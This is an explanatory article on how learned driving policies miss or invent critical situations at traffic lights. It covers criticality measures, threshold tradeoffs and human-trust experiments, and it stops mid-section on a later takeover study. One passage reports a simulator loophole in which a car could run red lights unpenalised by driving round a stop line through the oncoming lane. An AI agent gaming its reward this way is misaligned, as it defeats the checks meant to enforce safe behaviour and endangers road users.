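# Self-driving cars at traffic signals: missed and spurious safety-critical situations

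## Driving policies, traffic signals and the two kinds of error

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, and often with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). The driving policy is the part of the car's software that turns what the sensors detect into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers once wrote much of the policy by hand, as rules. Today it is often a neural network trained on data, and nobody can check in advance what such a network will do at every junction the car may reach.

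A critical situation is a moment in which a few actions are much better than the rest. Most moments of a drive are not critical. On an empty highway, for example, it hardly matters whether the car slows a little or drifts slightly to the left. A learned policy can make two opposite errors about critical situations. It misses one (a false negative) if it does not treat a red light ahead as critical. If it brakes urgently for a car far ahead, the critical situation is spurious (a false positive). *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes both errors with similar examples. Traffic signals are suitable for studying both because the law specifies what a car should do at each colour and an observer can usually tell when the policy makes an error.

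### How a policy learns to drive

A policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to every action a the car can take in situation s. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities favour good actions. The two main training methods differ in what determines which actions count as good.

In imitation learning, the policy is learned from recorded drives. The network receives a recorded scene and outputs an action or a planned path, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to shrink the gap between that output and what the human driver did. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy this way at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. The car still got stuck behind vehicles parked in narrow streets, or hit them, because small errors added up and took it into positions that the recordings did not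 cover. The team then added artificially disturbed drives, some of which ended in collisions or off the road, and penalised the network for those endings. Plain imitation has a further weakness at signals. If training measures only the distance between the planned and recorded paths, driving two metres too far is penalised the same on an open road as across a stop line.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a numerical reward instead of recorded driving. It drives by trial and error, normally in a simulator, and receives rewards for progress and penalties for crashes. Training raises the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The policy learns to obey a traffic law only to the extent that breaking it lowers this total. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the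 simulator represented a red light as a coloured stop line and penalised any car that crossed it. The line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, so a car could run the red light without penalty by going round the line through the oncoming lane.

Engineers also have to decide how much of the work to give to one network. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of separate modules for perception, planning and control. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and pedal commands. In Bansal and colleagues' intermediate design, a perception system drew a top-down picture of the scene, a learned network planned a path on that picture, and a controller translated the path into steering and acceleration. Engineers can inspect what one module passes to the next and find out whether the car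 failed to detect a lamp or detected it and drove on anyway. A pure end-to-end network has no such intermediate output to inspect, although some designers train theirs to output detected objects or depth as well.

### Levels of automation and kinds of test

How much an error matters depends partly on whether a human is there to correct it. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human must watch and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which US regulators began to investigate in 2025 after cars entered intersections on red, is a Level 2 system. At Level 4, the system drives without a human driver within set areas and conditions, as Waymo's robotaxis do. Some companies support Level 4 cars with remote assistance, in which staff outside the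 car respond to its requests for help with a scene. This helps when a car has stopped because its system can't resolve the scene, but does much less about a missed red light, since a system that has missed the light doesn't send a request.

Developers test policies in two ways, which *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares. In an open-loop test, the policy plans a path from a recorded drive without controlling the car, and the tester compares that path with what the recorded driver did next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, so each action changes what the car senses next and how surrounding traffic behaves.

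Open-loop tests are cheap to run and use real traffic, but they can completely hide a missed critical situation. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. Their network received the car's own recent motion as one of its inputs. In the recordings, a human who is about to stop has already begun to slow down, so a network can learn to stop only when the car is already slowing, without learning to respond to the sign. It will do well on a recorded drive, because the recorded motion already includes the slowing. When the network drives the car itself, nothing starts the slowing, and the car passes the sign. To fix this, the team hid the past motion in half of the training examples. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in the open-source simulator CARLA, likewise concludes that closely matching an expert's recorded actions is necessary but not sufficient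 for driving well.

Closed-loop tests also have faults. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), people often have to design the scenarios by hand, and the simulated road users may behave unrealistically. The *DriveE2E* benchmark instead replays real recorded traffic around the car, but the replayed road users don't react to it. For example, a replayed car will not brake if the policy stops in front of it for no reason.

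### What a car must get right at a signal

Passing a traffic signal correctly takes about eight steps. An end-to-end network does not need a separate part for each step, but the task still requires all of them. An error at any step can make the car miss a safety-critical situation or react to one that does not exist.

A self-driving car must first detect the signal's lamp. A lorry or a low sun can hide the lamp, and the car then enters the junction as if there were no signal. The car can also make the opposite error and detect a signal that does not exist, for instance by mistaking the red tail light of a bus for one.

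A large junction may have half a dozen lights in view, so the car must also work out which one governs its lane. If the left-turn arrow is red and the light for traffic going straight is green, a car in the left-turn lane that follows the wrong light will turn on red, and a car in the next lane that makes the same mistake will stop at its own green. In *ChauffeurNet*, the perception system matched lights to lanes and drew the centre of each lane in a shade of grey that showed the state of its light. It used the same shade for green and unknown, so at any given moment the policy could not tell an unknown light from a green one and could easily miss a critical situation. The policy in *DriveZero* (2026) receives unknown, red, yellow and green as four separate values, so training can at least teach it to be cautious when the state is unknown.

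*VLADriveBench* (2026) tested how accurately vision-language-action models, which write out their reasoning as well as planning a path, name the colour of traffic lights. When ORION mentioned a red light at close range, it named the colour correctly in only 54.0% of steps and called the light green in nearly half. Alpamayo R1 named the colour of green lights correctly in 40.9% of steps at medium range. A car that acts on a green light misread as red will stop unnecessarily. The later Alpamayo v1.5 stayed above 80% at every distance with data. A model's driving can differ from what it writes, so these figures measure how well it reads the colour and do not give the rate of wrong or missed stops.

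Next the car has to find the stop line. If it places the line three metres too far ahead, it stops on the pedestrian crossing. Testers call this a red-light overshoot, meaning that the planned or driven path crosses the stop line when the car should have stayed behind it. If the car mistakes another marking for the stop line, such as the edge of a mid-block pedestrian crossing, it stops far from the junction with nothing in front of it.

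Colour and line together still do not determine what the car may do, because the rule varies. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right on red after a full stop unless a sign forbids it. A flashing red light works like a stop sign, a flashing yellow means "proceed with caution", and a signal darkened by a power cut generally calls for an all-way stop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, notes in *Red light running* that a driver who turns right on red without fully stopping may count as a red-light runner. A policy that rolls through such a turn, or drives through a dark signal without stopping, has missed a critical situation, while one that waits at a flashing yellow for a green has responded to a spurious one.

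When the light is red, the car must stop, and how critical the situation is depends on its distance from the line. A car travelling at speed v with a steady deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is about 32 metres at 50 km/h and a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. At 100 metres from the line, several speeds are still acceptable, but by 35 metres the car has to brake. If it brakes too late, it overruns the line, whereas a car that makes an emergency stop at 100 metres has treated a harmless situation as urgent, even though the light is red.

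A stationary car may also set off wrongly when the neighbouring lane gets a green light, or it may never move because its software still detects red after the light has changed. *InterFuserDVS* (2026), a driving model for simulation, addresses the second problem with a timer that sends the car across if it has stood at a detected red for more than 50 seconds. This frees a car trapped by a false reading, but real red lights can last longer than 50 seconds, and the same rule would then send the car through a red light.

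Finally, the car has to move off when the light turns green. If a pedestrian is still in the crosswalk, the situation is critical again, and a policy that responds only to the light will miss her. A pedestrian waiting on the kerb does not make the situation critical, so a car that stays stopped because of her commits a green-light false stop, meaning that it stops, or plans to stop, at a green light although the way is clear.

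A scorer can count a legal crossing as a red-light violation if it gets the order of events wrong. Under the IIHS definition, a driver runs a red light only if they enter the intersection after the signal has turned red. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* includes a manual inspection of 110 red-light violations by one policy, and in about 84% of them the light changed after the car had passed the stop line. Most of these would probably not count as violations on the road.

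### The four outcomes, and wrong actions

Whether a situation is critical and whether the policy treats it so are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | The policy treats it as critical | The policy does not |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is critical | Recognised: the light is red and the car brakes for it | Missed: the light is red and the car drives on |
| The situation is harmless | Spurious: the light is green, the way is clear and the car brakes | Correctly ignored: the light is green, the way is clear and the car keeps going |

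Braking when there is no hazard, which drivers call phantom braking, is the most common visible form of spurious safety-critical situations, both at traffic signals and elsewhere.

The table leaves out one kind of failure, in which a policy recognises a critical situation but takes the wrong action. For example, the light turns yellow when the car has plenty of room to stop, but the car accelerates hard and reaches the signal after it has turned red. Huang and colleagues treat this as a separate error. The distinction matters to engineers because a policy that does not respond to red lights needs a different repair from one that responds the wrong way.

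An outside observer, however, sees only what the car does. If a policy misses a red light but the car in front stops, its own car will still stop, and nobody will notice the error. Overshoots and false stops are imperfect evidence of the two kinds of error.

### Why the two errors belong together

A car that never moves runs no red lights. For a fair account a tester needs two rates, and the natural unit for both is the signal approach, one arrival of a car at a signalled intersection:

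- overshoot rate = red approaches on which the car crosses the line ÷ all red approaches
- false-stop rate = green approaches on which the car stops although the way is clear ÷ all green approaches with a clear way

A car that stops at every signal, whatever its colour, has a 0% rate of missed safety-critical situations and a 100% rate of spurious ones. A car that ignores signals has the reverse. A maker could make either car look perfect by publishing only one of the two rates.

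Real systems sit between these extremes, and many have a setting that moves them towards one or the other. *InterFuserDVS* counts a light as red or yellow when its classifier gives that a probability above 0.7. With a threshold of 0.4, the car will miss fewer reds but stop at more greens. Better perception can reduce both errors, but changing the threshold alone reduces one and increases the other. Training can have the same effect. In the open-loop tests of *RedLight-VLA* (2026), extra training on traffic rules lowered a policy's rate of overshooting at red from 7.3% to 6.8% but raised its rate of false stops at green from 3.2% to 3.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each error is.

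Human drivers are the benchmark for missed red lights. The latest official table, in the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*, records 1,272 deaths in red-light running at American signals in 2022, up from 871 in 2018. That was 3% of all traffic deaths and 30% of those at signalled intersections. The IIHS count for 2023 is 1,086, and half of those killed were pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles hit by the red-light runners. The two bodies may count differently, so the lower figure does not show that the roads became safer. *National Stop on Red Week 2026* (2026), from the camera vendor Verra Mobility, cites an IIHS figure of 1,119 for 2024. That is again about 3% of the 39,254 road deaths reported for that year in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's fact sheet *Children* (2026).

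The rate at which humans run red lights is harder to compare with a policy's error rate. IIHS cites one study of five busy intersections in Virginia, which found one driver running a red light every 20 minutes at each intersection, and another of 19 intersections in four states, which found 3.2 an hour. Without the number of cars that arrived on red, these hourly counts do not give a human overshoot rate per signal approach.

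Sudden stops are dangerous too, though less so. Red-light cameras make human drivers stop more abruptly, and IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) estimates that, in a fleet without automatic emergency braking, intersections with cameras have 21% more rear-end crashes but 7% fewer crashes overall. Injury crashes fall by about a fifth, because the side-on collisions that the cameras prevent are much more dangerous than the rear-end ones. Those drivers were stopping at lights that had changed or were about to. A false stop at a steady green could well be riskier than these figures suggest, since the driver behind has less reason to expect it.

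## How a critical situation is defined

To count a missed critical situation, a tester has to determine whether the situation was critical and whether the policy treated it as critical. The tester can often use physics to determine whether it was critical, at least at a signal or behind another car. Elsewhere, a human has to judge. To determine whether the policy treated the situation as critical, Huang and colleagues use two formulas based on the policy's own numbers.

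### Entropy and action value

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choice over the available actions. It is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and highest for one that picks all actions equally often. For a list of actions it is

H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s),

in units called nats. Under the entropy definition, a state s is critical for the policy if H is below a threshold t. The reasoning is that a policy which strongly prefers a few actions has learned that the choice matters.

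The value definition starts from the action value Q(s, a), the total reward the car can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. A state is critical if the best action beats the average over all N actions by more than a threshold:

max Q(s, a) − (1/N) Σ Q(s, a) > t.

The left side measures how much worse choosing at random is expected to be than choosing well. Steering is continuous, so a tester has to divide it into steps before taking the average; Huang and colleagues used 200 steps.

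Suppose a car approaches a red light and can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Brake | Hold | Accelerate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 10 | −90 | −100 | Gap of 70 |
| Badly learned values | 10 | 9 | 8 | Gap of 1 |
| Probabilities, decided policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Entropy of 0.11 nats |
| Probabilities, undecided policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Entropy of 1.10 nats |

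The correct values average −60, which is 70 below the value of braking. The badly learned values average 9, only 1 below braking, so with a threshold of 5 the policy fails to identify the light as a critical situation. It still ranks braking first, and the car may well stop. But a small disturbance, such as glare on the camera, could make it rank holding speed above braking.

Entropy does not depend on which action is most probable. A policy that accelerates at the red light with probability 0.98 also has an entropy of 0.11 nats. Under the entropy definition, it has recognised a critical situation but chosen the wrong action, and a tester has to check the action itself to detect the error.

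### Why the training has to reward randomness

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward a policy for varying its actions. If braking has an expected return of 10, holding speed 9 and accelerating 8, the policy with the highest return always brakes, and its entropy is zero. Its entropy would also be zero on an empty road, so every state would count as critical.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, which adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. For a single decision, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 20, the correct values in the table produce probabilities of about 0.989, 0.007 and 0.004, while the badly learned ones produce 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The policy's entropy now reflects what is at stake. It is high where the choice of action matters little, since the entropy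 bonus outweighs the lost reward, and low where a wrong action would lose more reward than the bonus adds.

How informative the entropy is depends on α. With α = 200, even the correct values give probabilities of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.26 and an entropy of 1.07 nats, nearly the maximum. An entropy threshold is therefore of little use to a tester who doesn't know how large the bonus was.

In practice, Huang and colleagues found the value definition more reliable, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus without acting at random. They give the example of action clipping. If a simulator accepts steering commands from −1 to 1 and changes anything lower to −1, a policy that has to steer fully left can spread its outputs over many numbers below −1. Its entropy is then high even though the car does the same thing every time, so the entropy definition wrongly classifies the state as non-critical.

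### Stopping distance at a yellow light

Physics supplies a definition that does not depend on any policy. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and comfortable braking a, needs a distance of

v·t + v²/2a

to stop. At 50 km/h, a 1-second reaction adds 14 m to the 32 m of braking at 3 m/s², which makes 46 m in all. These are ordinary engineering values. An exercise in the University of Idaho's *Right of Way Change* uses the same reaction time and almost the same braking, and arrives at 184 feet (56 m) for a car at 35 mph.

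If the yellow lasts 3 seconds, a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h covers 42 m before the light turns red. A car 44 m from the line when the yellow begins can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) used the term "dilemma zone" for a stretch of road where a car can do neither. Their zone is longer because they required the car to clear the intersection before the red.

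The dilemma in this example is mild. At 44 m the car can still stop by braking at 3.2 m/s², slightly harder than is comfortable, or it can enter the intersection about 0.2 seconds late.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) turns the same reasoning into conditions that a tester can check. A cautious car may stop if it has room to brake before the intersection. It may cross if it will reach the entrance before the yellow ends, leave before the cross traffic gets its green, and still have room to stop for any obstacle on the far side. The choice matters when only one of these options is available, so a car that stops when it could also have crossed has made no error. With a 4-second yellow, a car between 46 and 56 m from the line could do either.

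Traffic engineers can remove the dilemma by timing the yellow properly. The US National Academies give the duration as t + v/(2a + 2Gg), where G is gravity and g is the slope of the road. On a level road at 50 km/h this comes to 3.3 seconds, in which the car covers its stopping distance of 46 m. On a 5% downhill slope it is 3.8 seconds. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) showed that the timing formula in the 1960 paper can eliminate the dilemma for a car at the speed limit. The Federal Highway Administration warns that if yellows are much longer, drivers may start to treat them as part of the green and run red lights on purpose.

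Whether a situation is critical also depends on who is driving. A computer that responds in 0.5 seconds needs 39 m to stop comfortably, so it has no dilemma zone even with the 3-second yellow. At 41 m from the line, the computer can either stop or go, but the situation is critical for a human with a 1-second reaction time, who has to go.

Designers can build this test into a policy's training. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), the reward at amber depends on whether the car can stop before the line with its maximum comfortable braking. At red, the simulator places an imaginary stationary car of zero length on the stop line, so the policy handles a red light as it would a stalled vehicle.

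### Safe following distance

For a real car ahead, which is usually moving, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, defined a minimum safe gap. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It assumes a reasonable worst case. The front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car goes on accelerating for its whole response time and only then brakes, less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops without a collision:

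d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking it then guarantees, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 15.25 m before it starts braking. It then covers another 80.1 m while braking at 6 m/s². The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 56.25 m, so the safe gap is about 39 m. A policy that brakes urgently at a gap of 90 m has therefore reacted to a spurious critical situation.

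When the gap is below 39 m, the situation is what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call dangerous, and after the response time the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. They prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead from behind, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance at a traffic light.

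Neither formula covers a pedestrian who steps into the crosswalk on green. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) write that most existing measures each apply to one kind of scenario, and mainly to encounters between vehicles. They propose a measure for pedestrians and cyclists, along with a system that predicts criticality for all road users. The system reached an F1-score of 0.96 on DeepAccident, a dataset of dangerous traffic scenes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and both missed and spurious detections lower the score.

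### Where to set the threshold

Each of these definitions contains a number that someone must choose, and a choice that reduces missed situations increases spurious ones. In the following-distance example, expecting the front car to brake at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 raises the safe gap from 39 to 50 m, and allowing for unlimited braking raises it to 95 m. Braking at 90 m, which is spurious under the other two assumptions, is then correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if cars allowed for unlimited braking, and they want regulators to set the values.

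Thresholds on entropy and value are harder to choose because they have no physical meaning. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the gap at the red light grows from 70 to 700 although nothing on the road has changed. In their user study of simulated highway driving, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the 10% of 10,000 recorded time steps with the largest value gaps. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed people the most critical state from each group.

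A quota like this would select 1,000 "critical" steps even on an empty road, and on a route where 1,500 steps were truly critical, it would leave out at least 500. It is a reasonable way to pick examples for people to review, but it can't be used to count errors.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a threshold that is easier to interpret. They define true criticality as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes n random actions in a row instead of its own, and they estimate it by running the simulation many times from the same moment. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss passes a limit that the user sets. Running these simulations live would be too slow, so they estimate the margin, with about 95% confidence, from a quick proxy such as the difference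 between the highest and lowest action values. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses, so a supervisor who watched only those moments would miss more than half of the losses.

Counting several steps in a row matters especially in driving. The action value assumes that the car acts as well as possible after the current step, which may last only a tenth of a second. A car 35 m from a red light at 50 km/h has to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop in time. If it delays braking by one step, it needs only slightly more, 2.9 m/s². After a delay of ten steps it needs 4.6 m/s², and after twenty it needs 13 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car can manage. The value gap for a single step can therefore stay small until very late, even when the policy's values are perfect. The gap of 70 in the earlier example makes sense only if each action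 lasts long enough to determine whether the car stops.

*Drowning in Routine* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, defines critical states without a threshold. It calls a state routine if every action the policy might take leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and critical otherwise. On a road, this would make almost every moment critical, because nearly any change of speed alters the arrival time slightly. It would also overlook the worst policies, because a policy that is certain to drive through a red light has only one action it might take, which makes the state routine.

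### Disagreement between people

Huang and colleagues compare the policy's critical states with those of a human expert, but acknowledge that experts may differ. People's judgements can differ widely at yellow lights. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, behavioural definition of the dilemma zone, as the stretch of road where between 10% and 90% of drivers stop. One estimate it cites places this zone between 5.5 and 2.5 seconds from the stop line. At 50 km/h, that is 76 to 35 m from the line, a stretch of about 40 m, compared with 4 m for the physical dilemma zone in the earlier example.

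Much of this disagreement seems to come from stable habits. Wei and colleagues gave a prediction model a written profile of each driver's past behaviour at yellow lights. In a driving-simulator dataset with 20 drivers, the model predicted whether a driver would stop, with an average accuracy of 90%, even for drivers left out of its training. Two careful judges could therefore consistently label the same approach to a signal in different ways.

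A tester can deal with this by using the whole range of human behaviour as the scale. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for cars that cut in ahead of the car under test. They calculated the least braking that would avoid a collision and compared it with human braking in recorded cut-ins, 11,701 of which they used to model the scenario. A case is high-risk if the braking it requires is in the hardest 1% of the human examples, and medium-risk if it is in the hardest 10% but not the hardest 1%. If a case requires harder braking than any recorded driver managed, they class it as infeasible and leave it out of the test.

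Leaving out such cases keeps the test fair. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that very difficult tests can lead to false rejections, and looks for the most critical test cases that a car can still pass safely. It also counts it as a mistake if the car doesn't move when it could have.

Under the value definition, a situation in which no action can prevent a crash is dangerous but not critical. For example, if braking, holding and accelerating are worth −90, −95 and −100, the gap is only 5.

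### When the learned values are wrong

A policy's value gap is only as accurate as the values the policy has learned. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the gap on robot arms by training imitation policies on recorded demonstrations, with more weight on the moments that a criticality measure marked as important. If the measure is good, the resulting policy should succeed more often. Averaged over four simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each, the success rate was 48.5% with equal weighting and 46.0% with weighting by the value gap. Weighting by the gap raised the success rate on two tasks and lowered it on the other two.

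They explain that the average covers all possible actions, including extreme ones the robot almost never tries, so the network's estimates have to be accurate for all of them. A driving policy probably has the same weakness. Few recordings show a car accelerating hard towards a red light, so a network trained on driving recordings has little basis for estimating the value of that action.

Ciftci and colleagues' own measure, SCRIM, raised the average success rate to 61.5%. It measures how much worse the outcome can become if a small error δ is added to the expert's action:

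C(s) = max Q̄(s, a + δ) − Q̄(s, a),

where a is the expert's action, Q̄ is higher for worse outcomes, and the maximum covers all errors up to a fixed size. A second network learns to find the most damaging error. In a hammering task, SCRIM peaked just before the gripper closed on the handle, when a slight misalignment would ruin the grasp. The value gap missed that moment and peaked during contact instead.

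For a car, the permitted size of the error would determine which failures are covered. A car that needs to brake at 3 m/s² to stop at the line but brakes at 2.5 m/s² overruns it by about 6 m. A limit of 0.5 m/s² on the error would therefore cover this overshoot but not a complete failure to brake. The second network learns by causing failures, so for driving it would have to train in a simulator.

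Another remedy is to change what the best action is compared with. *Critical-State RL* (2026), a study of language-model agents that use software tools, subtracts the average value under a reference policy, whereas Huang and colleagues subtract the average over all actions. If the reference driver at the red light brakes with probability 0.98, the average is 7.9 and the gap shrinks from 70 to 2.1. This gives absurd actions less influence. But with a competent reference driver, the gap at a red light is so small that the tester would need a much lower threshold to flag it as critical.

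Grushin and colleagues measure outcomes in simulation instead of using learned values, but they compare random actions with the policy's own. Suppose a policy always accelerates at the red light and receives a reward of −100, while random actions would average −60. The true criticality, which is the policy's reward minus that average, is −40, so the policy's mistake makes the red light look harmless. To catch missed lights, a tester should compare random actions with a good driver's action instead.

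Good overall performance does not show that the values are right either. One of Grushin and colleagues' agents scored close to the maximum in the game Pong, yet its network seemed to underestimate the importance of a range of situations.

### Planners that output a single path

Many driving networks output one planned path and no probabilities, so they have no useful entropy. If a tester treats the single path as a certain choice, every state has zero entropy and counts as critical. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such a network may also average several valid choices. If half the recorded drivers stop at the line on a yellow light and the other half end up 40 m past it, the average path ends 20 m past the line, possibly in the middle of the junction.

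Some newer planners produce many candidate paths at each moment. The one in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) draws 128, and a simple rule stops the car if the variance in their speeds passes a threshold. On one set of simulated routes, the best threshold reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre, but red-light violations rose from 0.12 to 0.13. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Lower thresholds made the car brake more often and could keep it from finishing its route in time, while higher ones helped less.

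The result for red lights is unsurprising, because a planner that has not detected the light can produce 128 paths that all cross the line. The measure also produced apparent false alarms. The team inspected the 100 moments with the greatest disagreement and found no visible cause in 17.

Wintel and colleagues treat a wide spread as the warning sign, whereas Huang and colleagues' entropy definition uses a narrow one. Other recent work also uses a wide spread. *CARL* (2025) reports higher entropy in the critical states of language-model agents, and *DiVeR* (2026) uses disagreement among a robot's candidate actions as its criticality score. In a driving study, *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), Guillen-Perez trained five imitation models on different parts of the data and gave more training weight to moments on which they disagreed. This cut the collision rate in simulation from 16.0% to 5.5%.

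The difference comes from the training. A policy trained with an entropy bonus spreads its choices where the choice does not matter. An imitation policy has no such bonus, so it spreads its choices where the recorded drivers differed or where it had too few training examples. Nearly all drivers brake at a steady red light and hold their speed on an empty road, so the imitation policy's spread is narrow in both situations, although only the red light is critical. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a high-entropy step can be safe and a low-entropy one confidently wrong. A tester has to know how the policy was trained before treating either high or low entropy as a sign of a critical situation.

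If a planner predicts the reward of each candidate plan, a tester can calculate a value gap from those predictions instead of relying on entropy. In one scene in *SAFER* (2026), a simulated car meets an oncoming car at a junction, and the predicted rewards of all the candidates lie between 0.95 and 1.05 per step, so the choice between them hardly matters. But the comparison covers only the plans that the planner considered. If none of them stops at the line, the tester cannot tell from their rewards how good stopping would have been.

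*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) trains a network to estimate directly whether the original policy can continue safely. When the estimate is low, a second policy corrects the driving until the estimate rises above 0.9 and the original policy resumes control. In a hazardous scene from recorded traffic, the original policy resumed control after 9.9 seconds. A lower threshold would return control sooner but might do so while the situation was still critical, and a higher one would prolong corrections the car no longer needed.

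## Experiments on people who judge or supervise a driving policy

A person can also correct a policy by refusing to use it or by taking over when it is about to make a mistake. Both require knowing where the policy is weak. Huang and colleagues proposed showing people the situations that are critical according to the policy's own numbers. They tested this in 2018 in two experiments with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

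### Hand-made errors in Pong

The first experiment used the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A moment is critical for a player when the ball has almost reached their paddle, and harmless while the ball is travelling towards the opponent. The 72 participants looked at six moments of play and agreed that two of them were critical. They then learned about a policy in one of six ways, looked at the same six moments again, and decided for each whether they would take control from the policy.

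One group learned only that the policy wins in 95% of cases. Each of the other five groups saw a small set of critical states, which the researchers had assembled by hand to contain at most one error. One set was correct, and another left out the moments when the paddle has to move up at once. Two sets included a moment that was not critical, and in the last set the policy recognised a critical moment but moved the paddle wrongly.

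Participants who saw the wrong move trusted the policy less than the group that saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missed and spurious states did not significantly lower any of the three ratings. Participants who saw them took control somewhat more often in the two critical moments, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

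Needless takeovers were also common. Almost half of the people who had watched the policy handle a critical moment correctly still chose to take control in a similar one.

A missed situation is harder to notice than a spurious one because the viewer never sees it. If a policy treats an empty crosswalk as critical, the crosswalk appears on the screen and looks wrong. If the policy ignores red lights, the screen shows sensible situations, and the viewer has to realise unprompted that none of them includes a red light.

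### Two highway policies

For the second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The better policy crashed once per 700 timesteps and the worse one once per 640. The rates were close partly because the policies could steer but not brake, which made many crashes unavoidable. However, the worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

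For each policy, the researchers picked ten critical states by grouping similar states and taking the most critical one from each group. Without the grouping, many of the examples could have been near-duplicates, such as successive moments of one overtaking manoeuvre. A clustering algorithm grouped the states by comparing the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes its action.

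If a tester used this method in a city and none of the ten examples showed a red light, it would be hard to tell why. The policy might not treat red lights as critical, the recorded drive might not have included any, or a more critical moment might have been chosen to represent their group. A network that cannot tell red from green would probably also put approaches to red and green lights in the same group.

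Each of the 60 participants judged both policies. One group saw the ten critical states, a second watched one minute of each policy's driving, and a third saw how each policy acted at randomly chosen moments. The last two were comparison conditions that represented what a person would happen to see while riding in the car.

Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in a set of traffic situations, seven of them critical. Only those who had seen the critical states took control significantly more from the worse policy (p = 0.001). They also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but the difference was significant only for a question about whether they agreed with the policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

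This is good evidence that people could tell these two policies apart, but the experiment tested only this pair. At least two of the worse policy's ten critical states were spurious, which may have helped people recognise it. A policy whose only fault was a missed situation could be much harder to recognise. People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control, even from the worse policy. This avoids needless takeovers, but it is dangerous if the policy fails.

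Huang and colleagues left open whether people should trust a policy that performs very well but has senseless critical states. They suspect people should not, because such a policy will probably fail in situations unlike its training. This is plausible, since a policy with badly learned values may stop at red lights until something unusual, such as glare, disturbs it. To test this, researchers would need to compare the performance of many policies with similar scores in unfamiliar conditions.

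### Later studies of selected behaviour

The closest later experiment measured when people would choose to take over, but not how much they said they trusted the policy. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) built a highway policy with a known fault. It drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either only accelerated or only slowed down. The 160 participants watched five recorded episodes, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would rather take control.

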